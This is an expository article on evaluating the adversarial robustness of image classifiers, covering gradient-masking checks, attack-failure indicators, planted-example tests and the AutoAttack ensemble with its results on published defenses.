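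An attack designed by hand has no obvious stopping point. For the per-class detectors, Tramèr and colleagues had to explain why they believed accuracy would not fall much below 11% and 37%. They noted that both the defense and their attack were simple, which left less room for masked gradients or programming errors. Images optimized without limit to raise a detector's score also came to look like that detector's class, as happens with other robust models. Finally, they doubled the number of PGD steps to 200 and ran the attack from ten random starting points, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

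## Checks that the attack itself is working

Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of PGD steps against the per-class detectors to test their own attack. Comparing several attacks can also expose a faulty one. If a weak attack finds an adversarial example for an image and a supposedly stronger attack does not, the stronger one has missed an example known to exist.

Many items in the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues rely on this reasoning. They sorted common mistakes into severe flaws that can invalidate any claim of robustness, pitfalls that apply to many defenses, and pitfalls that apply to only a few. They included each item because they knew of several broken defenses whose flaws it would have revealed.

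### What the defense claims

Some evaluations go wrong before anyone runs an attack, because the claim is too vague to test. The checklist therefore includes stating a precise threat model, with reasons for the chosen distance and perturbation budget. If the defense is meant for security, the threat model should describe a plausible attacker. It should not restrict how the attacker searches. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which someone could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

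Authors must also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, except for any secret that the defender can replace and an attacker cannot extract. One leak of an irreplaceable secret would break the defense for good, and a secret that an attacker could extract through queries would offer no lasting protection. A network's weights make a poor secret because replacing them means retraining the network.

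A model can also look robust because it sacrifices performance on clean inputs. A detector that rejects every input will never accept an adversarial example. Authors should therefore report clean accuracy and, if the system can reject inputs, show how the choice of threshold affects clean inputs.

Authors should release their code and the trained model they tested. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the 2018 conference defenses, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them.

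### Results that a working attack cannot produce

Raising the perturbation budget must never lower the attack success rate. Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so an adversarial example for the smaller budget is valid for the larger one. An attack that succeeds on an image at 4/255 but fails at 8/255 has failed to find an adversarial example that exists. A plot of accuracy against budget makes such reversals easy to see.

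The plot should extend to budgets at which the attack always succeeds. An attacker with no limit can swap in an image from another class, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing well before that point, but how soon depends on the dataset. People can often still read a handwritten digit after an ℓ∞ change of 0.3, while a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable.

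Both checks expose a failed attack in a recent study of voting machines. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, then attacked them with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One network's accuracy rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. It was still 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker can turn any image into any other.

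The cause was rounding. For one image of a marked bubble, the network's logits were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "not marked". The softmax function turns these into probabilities of almost exactly 1 and about 10⁻⁴³, and the computer rounded the second to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the correct answer, which here gave

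$$[1,\,0]-[1,\,0]=[0,\,0]$$

The attack had no direction to follow because the gradient was zero. When Mahmood and colleagues instead used the difference between the two logits as the loss, the network's accuracy was 0% at every budget they tried. As far as they knew, nobody had previously reported gradient masking in a model without a defense. The checks are therefore useful even when nobody has tried to hide the gradients.

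An iterative attack should also do at least as well as a single-step attack, because it can start in the same direction and then adjust using new gradients. If it does worse, the later gradients may be misleading or the step size may be wrong. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss for a single image at each step. If the loss does not move mostly in the attacker's favour, a smaller step may help.

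White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks. An attacker who can read the model's internals can always ignore them and run a black-box attack, so the extra access cannot make the attacker weaker. If an attack that uses only the model's outputs succeeds more often than PGD, gradient masking is the likely cause. The same applies to adversarial examples transferred from a similar model, and to random noise. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing noise with a few hundred thousand random samples on about a hundred images. If this finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, the PGD attack needs improvement.

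These comparisons are less informative for randomized defenses, which also defeated most gradient-free attacks available in 2019.

### Attacks that stop too soon or aim badly

Doubling the number of attack iterations should not change the result. If it does, the original attack had not converged, and the reported accuracy depends partly on when the evaluators stopped it. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries, and one defense required a million steps of white-box gradient descent. This test can miss a broken attack, because an attack with a zero gradient makes no progress however many iterations it runs.

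Evaluators should also start the attack from at least ten random points and try both targeted and untargeted versions. An untargeted attack usually lowers the score of the correct class, while a targeted attack raises the score of a particular wrong class. Sometimes only the targeted attack works, even though the untargeted one is easier in theory.

A long list of attacks adds little if they are all variants of PGD. Testing with only the attack used in adversarial training is particularly risky, because the model may have learned to resist only that attack.

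Other checklist items help evaluators find which part of a defense is stopping the attack. For a randomized defense, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random numbers to a single draw. If the designers attribute the robustness to randomness, the attack should now succeed. If it still fails, it probably has another fault, which evaluators should repair before gradually restoring the randomness. Evaluators can also remove the protective parts of a defense and keep the changes its designers made for other reasons. If the model still resists attack, this suggests that one of those other changes is interfering with the attack.

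Anyone who invents an attack for a particular defense should first test it on models known to be vulnerable, including some made vulnerable on purpose, because it is easy to design an attack that fails on every model.

### Counting the worst result for each image

Even if every attack works, evaluators can add up the results wrongly. The threat model lets the attacker choose a different method for each image, so an image counts as robust only if the model withstands every attack on it. In this invented example, three attacks each try to fool a model on the same five images:

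| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

Averaging over the three attacks gives an accuracy of 67%, and reporting only the strongest gives 60%. But an attacker who tries all three will fool the model on four of the five images, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%. In general, for a set of attacks *A* and *N* images *xᵢ* with correct labels *yᵢ*:

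$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=y_i\right]\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=y_i\right]$$

The left side picks the strongest attack for each image and then averages the results over all images. The right side first averages each attack's results over all images and then picks the single strongest attack.

Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the two figures are often very close, because one attack usually succeeds on most of the images where the others succeed. The per-image figure also makes defenses easier to compare. Without it, authors may report that one model is more robust to attack X and another to attack Y, which isn't very informative if X is strong and Y is weak.

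### Defenses that pass the checks anyway

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defense could pass every item, and the original paper on adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses at the time, does not satisfy all of them. They ask readers not to follow the list mechanically and expect the common mistakes to change over time.

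Some researchers still used the checks mechanically. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of gradient masking, which closely match the comparisons above: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, unbounded attacks fail, random sampling finds adversarial examples, and larger budgets do not help. Researchers proposing randomized defenses began to cite the absence of all five as proof that their gradients were sound.

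Popovic and colleagues found a counterexample in a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network had 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD without the noise and 60.6% with it. The noisy network had 71.2% accuracy under a single-step attack, so the iterative attack was stronger, as it should be. But averaging 25 gradients at each step reduced the noisy network's accuracy to 44.5%, below the 50.9% measured without noise. The comparison between the first two attacks had looked normal because the noise weakened both.

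### Indicators of attack failure

The checklist leaves much to the judgment of the person using it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, argue that researchers mostly neglected it because it was hard to apply, and turned several of its warnings into measurements that a program can make. Each of their six indicators corresponds to one way in which a gradient attack fails:

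- **No usable gradient.** The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error.
- **Unstable loss.** The loss changes sharply between almost identical inputs.
- **Discarded success.** The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not adversarial.
- **Incomplete search.** The loss is still improving when the attack stops.
- **Failed transfer.** The result fools the simplified model that the attacker used but not the real defense.
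- **Stuck search.** The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

To measure instability, Pintor and colleagues calculate the loss *L₀* at the original input and the losses *L₁* to *Lₛ* at *s* random points very close to it:

$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right)$$

They used 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 and raised an alarm if the average change was 10% or more. To check convergence, they tracked the best loss so far and raised an alarm if at least 1% of its total improvement came in the last ten steps.

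The third failure had not been reported before and affected the PGD code in the four most popular Python libraries for such attacks. PGD does not always improve from one step to the next, especially on a noisy model, so its last point may be worse than an earlier one. Keeping the best point found during the attack solves the problem with almost no extra computation.

Pintor and colleagues then repeated the original attacks on seven defenses and fixed the problems the indicators had detected. They measured each accuracy on 100 test inputs, so each input counts for one percentage point.

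| Defense | Main failures in the original attack | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient, stuck search | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable loss, discarded success, incomplete and stuck search | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable loss, discarded success, incomplete search | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained to give varied predictions | Incomplete and stuck search | 48% | 0% |
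| Detector based on noise and class boundaries | Incomplete and stuck search | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | No usable gradient, failed transfer | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs | Incomplete and stuck search | 75% | 3% |

They also tested an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, whose accuracies under PGD were 0% and 48%. No indicator triggered on either. But they knew in advance that most of the original evaluations in the table were wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect known failures but doesn't measure how often they detect unfamiliar ones.

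On k-Winners-Take-All, two of the indicators were still positive after the repairs, which suggested that accuracy could fall below 9%. This is consistent with the much lower accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues had reached with ten times as many random points.

Pintor and colleagues also ran two versions of an automated PGD attack on six published robust models, most of them from RobustBench. For each model, the attack failed on at least two of ten images even with no perturbation limit, so they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. Their warning is fair, since the attack evidently gets stuck. However, an unbounded attack has to travel much further than one limited to 8/255, so its failure does not show how much a better attack would lower the models' accuracy at 8/255.

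The program can detect a failed transfer or a stuck search, but fixing either usually requires someone to design a new loss by hand. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known types of bug but cannot show that a program has no bugs.

### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators monitor an attack as it runs, but an attack can also be tested on a problem with a known solution. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) alter a defended model so that each image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then run the original attack on it. If the attack cannot find these examples, its failure on the real defense is not good evidence that the defense is robust.

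Most classifiers consist of many layers that turn an image into a list of features, followed by one last layer that turns the features into class scores. The test keeps the feature layers *f\**, where most defenses do their work, and replaces the last layer. For each test image *x*, it has four steps:

1. Draw many random points well inside the perturbation budget around *x*, and at least one point *x_b* at exactly the maximum distance ε.
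2. Compute the features of all these points.
3. Train a new last layer *g* to put *x* and the inner points in class 0 and the outer point in class 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new two-class model, starting from *x*.

The new model *h* then satisfies:

$$h=g\circ f^{*},\qquad h(x)=0,\qquad h(x_b)=1,\qquad \mathcal{D}(x,x_b)=\varepsilon$$

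The outer point lies within the budget and receives a different label from the original image, so it is an adversarial example. The attack succeeds if it finds this point or any other that the model puts in class 1. The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original model's, because very large or small scores can by themselves make a weak attack fail.

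The planted example must be neither too easy nor too hard to find. As a control, random guessing is allowed about as many tries as the attack has queries. If guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test can't show whether the attack works. Adding inner points makes the test harder, and adding outer points makes it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random guessing still does much worse.

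Systems with a separate detector need two versions of the test. In one, the attack must find a planted example that the detector does not flag. An attack that ignores the detector might still succeed, because a detector tuned for the original task may rarely flag anything in the new one. The other version therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector flags. Only an attack that takes account of the detector should pass both.

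Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defenses involved. The other two had no known break, so they show whether the test can reveal problems that weren't already known.

One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, and their attack on it found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Correcting this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 let the attack find the planted example every time. The corrected attack also reduced the defense's robust accuracy from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

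The other was a detector that its designers had tested with an attack that didn't account for it. Their attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test. A new attack that also imitated the features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Zimmermann and colleagues think the test should shift the burden of proof away from a defense's critics, who normally have to produce adversarial examples against it. They compare this to having to refute a flawed proof by proving the opposite theorem, when a mathematician need only point to the faulty line. They think a failed test should be enough to withdraw confidence from an evaluation, even though the defense might still turn out to be robust.

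### What a planted example can miss

Two of the thirteen evaluations were flawed but passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. If the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could push it back to the right answer, which counted in the defense's favour. The altered model classifies every starting image correctly, so this error cannot show up in the test. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to a bug in how a program calls a correct function. In the other evaluation, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

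An attack that fails the test can still be useful. For four of the defenses, later attacks scored below 0.95 but still greatly reduced the measured accuracy. Those attacks were good enough to refute the original claims, although better ones probably exist.

The test also depends on replacing the last layer. If that layer causes the gradient masking, an attack may succeed on the altered model and still fail on the original. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to an ensemble and to a classifier that compares features with fixed target vectors. They expect the test to be difficult or impossible to adapt to some other designs, such as classifiers built on generative models, and advise the designers of unusual defenses to write their own tests.

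### Newer ways to detect a failed attack

Choosing the right attack does not help if its code is faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks with the same limit on computation. For each network, it combines the results into a curve showing the lowest accuracy that any attack caused at each perturbation budget. An attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes to this one. The self-adjusting version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the loss function and the number of restarts. However, the combined curve is only as good as the attacks in the collection, so a poor attack can still get a high score on a network that withstands all of them.

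*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a graded measure of gradient masking in place of pass-or-fail signs. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens models before a full evaluation by combining three signals, including the gap between white-box and black-box attacks. The combination worked better than any single signal. Of the configurations it flagged, 92% had gradient masking, but this figure does not measure how many masked models the screening missed.

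Smooth, steady improvement during an attack does not show that its result is accurate. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing. The average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished these networks better. The study covers one small architecture and one easy dataset, but its result fits the purpose of loss curves and gradient agreement, which can reveal a failed optimization but do not measure robustness.

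Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, also plant examples, but during training and for a different purpose. They give a small share of the training images a wrong label, choosing images that probably lie close to a class boundary. After training, they search for a perturbation within the budget that makes the model predict the original label. They tested this on an adversarially trained network with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images relabelled and a budget of 8/255. The search succeeded on 91.10% of the images whose wrong label the network had learned, while an ordinary attack at the same budget had a 36.82% success rate.

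The ordinary attack could still have been working properly despite the difference. Jung and Szyller chose images that were likely to be vulnerable, and the attack only had to restore a label that matched the picture. Their method is meant to find a defense's weakest points, which an average over the test set can hide even when the attack works.

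## AutoAttack: a fixed set of attacks with no settings to tune

The checks in the previous section can show that an attack isn't working, but someone still has to find a better step size, loss function or number of restarts. Croce and Hein (2020) set out to remove those choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues could evaluate their defenses badly, and they thought this was because no existing procedure worked on every new defense without retuning.

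Croce and Hein's procedure, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings for every model and dataset. The user supplies only the model, the test images and the perturbation budget. AutoAttack is therefore a static attack. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for any new defense and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It is still widely used, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes it as the current standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard.

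Croce and Hein attributed many overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. They also noted that most papers tested only with PGD or weaker versions of it. Two of AutoAttack's components are therefore improved versions of PGD, and the others are existing attacks that search in quite different ways.

### Auto-PGD

A large step size lets PGD cover the allowed region quickly but makes it overshoot good points, while a small one may leave it stuck in a poor area. Croce and Hein also observed that the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running many iterations is weak evidence that an attack is strong. Standard PGD does not adjust to the number of iterations available or to a lack of progress.

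Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with very large steps and halves them when progress slows. At each iteration it takes an ordinary projected gradient step to a provisional point *z*, then adds some of the previous movement:

$$z^{(k+1)}=\Pi\left(x^{(k)}+\eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\left(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

Here η is the step size and Π is the projection back into the perturbation budget. The second formula weights the new step by 0.75 and the previous change by 0.25. Including the previous change, a technique called momentum, makes the path less erratic while the steps are large. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack uses the gradient scaled to length 1 instead of its sign.

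The initial step size is 2ε, so one gradient step can move a colour value from the bottom of its allowed range to the top. At a budget of 8/255, the initial step size is 16/255.

At certain iterations, called checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve the step size. It does so if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

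The second condition catches searches that repeat the same steps without improving. For example, a search could loop through four steps in which the loss rises three times and then falls back to where it started. It would keep passing the 75% test even though its best loss had stopped improving.

Whenever the attack halves its step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps search a smaller area, so they are best used around the most promising point.

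The checkpoints are fixed fractions *p* of the total number of iterations, starting with *p₀* = 0 and *p₁* = 0.22:

$$p_{j+1}=p_j+\max\left(p_j-p_{j-1}-0.03,\;0.06\right)$$

Each gap between checkpoints, as a fraction of the total iterations, is 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06. AutoAttack uses 100 iterations, so the gaps are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, and the checkpoints are at iterations 0, 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. To keep its step size at iteration 22, the attack must have raised the loss in at least 17 of the first 22 steps. If it halves the step at every checkpoint from iteration 22 to iteration 93, a step of 16/255 shrinks to an eighth of 1/255. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint would come at iteration 220, which allows a much longer search with large steps.

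Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving each attack the same number of iterations and restarts. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Under the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with mean accuracy at 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often best.

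Auto-PGD's more important advantage is reliability, because the best fixed step size for plain PGD varies so much between models. One defense had 17.0% accuracy against plain PGD with steps of ε/10, but 4.4% with steps of 2ε. Another had 1.9% with the small steps and 9.7% with the large ones. Without any adjustment, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 4.5% on the first defense and 1.9% on the second. It did worse than plain PGD mostly on models with masked gradients, where PGD with steps of 2ε acts like a random search that the gradients only loosely guide.

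### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. In the voting-machine study, the model was almost certain, so the computer rounded this difference to zero. A model can be this confident without being robust, because multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 raises the confidence without changing any prediction.

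Carlini and Wagner's attacks often use the highest wrong logit minus the correct one as the loss. This margin is positive exactly when the model is wrong, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein's alternative, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), divides it by another difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here *zᵢ* is the logit of class *i*, *y* is the correct class, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. A constant added to all the logits cancels in each difference, and a positive constant that multiplies them all cancels in the ratio.

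Suppose a model gives three classes the logits 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. The table shows what happens when all three logits are 10 or 100 times larger.

| Logits | Probabilities minus the correct answer | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 5 | −0.124, 0.118, 0.006 | −0.4 |
| 100, 80, 50 | about −2 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻²² | −0.4 |
| 1,000, 800, 500 | about −10⁻⁸⁷, 10⁻⁸⁷, 10⁻²¹⁷ | −0.4 |

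PGD uses only the sign of the gradient under an ℓ∞ budget, so a tiny gradient would be enough. But networks normally use single-precision numbers, which cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. In the last row, the computed gradient is therefore exactly zero, and PGD has no sign to follow.

This problem affected a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, which had 81.30% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD reduced the model's accuracy only to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with the DLR loss. Dividing the model's logits by a constant also made PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

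For a correctly classified input, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it is positive only when the model misclassifies the input. If the attack changes the logits above to 8, 10 and 5, the loss becomes +0.4. The formula needs at least three classes, so it could not have been used on the two-class ballot networks.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which moves the input towards a chosen wrong class *t*:

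$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator has to change because *t* may be the third-ranked class. With the original denominator, the loss would then be (*z*₍₃₎ − *z*₍₁₎)/(*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎) = −1 whatever the logits were, so its gradient would be zero. Including the fourth-largest logit in the denominator prevents this.

The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, but ImageNet has 999. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, this targeted attack beat five untargeted runs on 35 of 36 models. On one CIFAR-10 model, it reduced accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

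### FAB and Square Attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, where PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. Around the current point, FAB treats the logits as linear functions of the input, so the boundary between the correct class *y* and another class *t* becomes a flat surface. Under the ℓ2 distance, that surface is at a distance of about

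$$\frac{|z_y-z_t|}{\lVert\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_t\rVert_2}$$

FAB moves towards the nearest point on this surface while staying close to the original image. When it finds a misclassified image, it tries points between that image and the original to make the change smaller. AutoAttack counts the result as a success if the change fits within the perturbation budget. Because FAB uses the gradients of the logits directly, the rounding of probabilities does not affect it.

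The original FAB used the boundaries with all the other classes at every step, which required a separate gradient for each logit. This took too much time and memory on datasets with many classes, so AutoAttack uses a version that handles one target class at a time, again for nine targets.

Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change only if the model's scores move closer to a misclassification. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. Square Attack is usually weaker than a white-box attack on a model with useful gradients, but it can still succeed when the gradients are misleading.

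AutoAttack runs four attacks in order: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, FAB, and Square Attack. Each white-box run has 100 iterations. Each attack runs only on the images that all earlier attacks failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The result is the per-image worst case described in the previous section.

AutoAttack's PyPI download page, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, lists some later additions, including a version for the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) and automatic warnings when the standard version may not suit a model.

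### Forty-nine published models

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent defense papers, 43 built for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. They used the original trained models when available and otherwise retrained them with the authors' code. For all but one model, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

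AutoAttack's corrections changed the ranking of the defenses. Five CIFAR-10 models with reported accuracies between 57% and 69% at 8/255 had only 27% to 37% under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model had a lower reported accuracy, 47.04%, but scored higher than all five under AutoAttack, at 44.04%.

The table below compares the components on five of the models. The first is by Pang and colleagues, the second by Chan and colleagues, the third by Wang and Zhang, and the last two by Mądry and colleagues.

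| Model | Reported accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target vectors, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularization, CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
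| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Pang and colleagues' defense shows why the set needs attacks with different losses. It uses a fixed target vector for each class, and its widely spaced logits leave cross-entropy with almost no gradient. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, nearly as high as on clean images. Switching to the targeted DLR loss, which depends only on ratios of logit differences, reduced accuracy to zero. Improving only the step size would therefore have made the model look very robust.

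The opposite happened with Chan and colleagues' model. The cross-entropy attack reduced its accuracy to nearly zero, while FAB and Square Attack left more than half the images correctly classified. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack was the strongest component and FAB found no adversarial examples.

The attacks also succeed on different images. On Wang and Zhang's model, the best single attack left 29.10% accuracy, but the model classified only 26.93% of the images correctly under all four. Croce and Hein also compared each attack with the best one on the same model. The largest gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. It was less than 12 for Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, which makes that attack the safest of the four to run alone.

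### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein adjusted the set of attacks for models that draw random numbers for each input. Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients per step (Expectation over Transformation) and uses the untargeted losses. Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the model, and stops after 1,000 iterations. Croce and Hein left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight random variation can make them fail.

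Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven and by more than 25 in three. Cross-entropy worked slightly better than DLR, unlike on the deterministic models. Maximizing cross-entropy keeps reducing the model's confidence in the correct class even after the model first misclassifies the example, so the example is more likely to fool the model on the next random draw.

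These nine tests are narrower evidence than the 49 deterministic ones. Six of them used one family of models, at two budgets, whose reported figures Croce and Hein had to estimate. Randomness had little effect in that family, so they attacked its deterministic version and reused the results.

ME-Net, the pixel-deleting defense, is a better test because Tramèr and colleagues had attacked it by hand. For the version without adversarial training, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 18.2%, while they measured 15%. For the adversarially trained version, AutoAttack measured 26.3% and they measured 32%. The two groups may have used different test images, but a fixed set of attacks adjusted for randomness evidently came close to an adaptive attack on this defense.

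### How tight the estimate is

AutoAttack failed to lower the reported accuracy of only one model, which came from Qin and colleagues. They had run PGD for 200 iterations from each of 180 starting points, or 36,000 iterations per image, and reported 52.81% accuracy. AutoAttack measured 52.84%, a difference of three images if both figures cover all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. AutoAttack's three white-box attacks together use at most 1,900 iterations per image.

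Both tests rely mainly on gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples, so their agreement doesn't show that the true figure is near 52.8%. Proofs give firmer evidence but are rarely available. One MNIST model has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%.

Another way to judge AutoAttack's estimate is to add more attacks and see how far it falls. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran 17 attacks on ten of the top CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Accuracy against all 17 combined was 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's estimate on nine of the models, or 7 to 18 images out of 10,000, and 0.99 points below it on the tenth.

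One of the 17 was their own Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which maximizes the highest wrong probability minus the correct one, *p*max − *p_y*. The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of two familiar ones:

$$\nabla_x(p_{\max}-p_y)=p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y)+p_{\max}\,\nabla_x(\log p_{\max})$$

The first term lowers the probability of the correct class, and the second raises the probability of the most probable wrong class. As that wrong class becomes more probable, the second term gains weight, so the attack gradually concentrates on one wrong class. Each run first optimizes only one of the two probabilities, then the difference between them.

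PMA alone matched or nearly matched AutoAttack on most of the ten CIFAR-10 models in 3% of the running time. Adding a multi-targeted attack, which aims Auto-PGD at several wrong classes in turn, reduced accuracy by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points. Together, the two attacks reduced accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack on all 29 models that Xie and colleagues tested, in a quarter of the time.

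Unlike DLR, the probability margin has zero gradient when large logits make *p_y* round to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0. This hardly matters on the adversarially trained models in the comparison, but it might on a model like Pang and colleagues', so the margin's small gain in the comparison may not carry over to such a model.

### Cheaper and stronger successors

Some researchers have shortened AutoAttack because it takes a long time to run. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each component adds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one adversarially trained network at 8/255, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy had a success rate of 28.6%, and adding the targeted version raised it to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack added nothing, although they took more than three quarters of the running time. Results on two other adversarially trained networks were similar. On the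 k-Winners-Take-All defense, however, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

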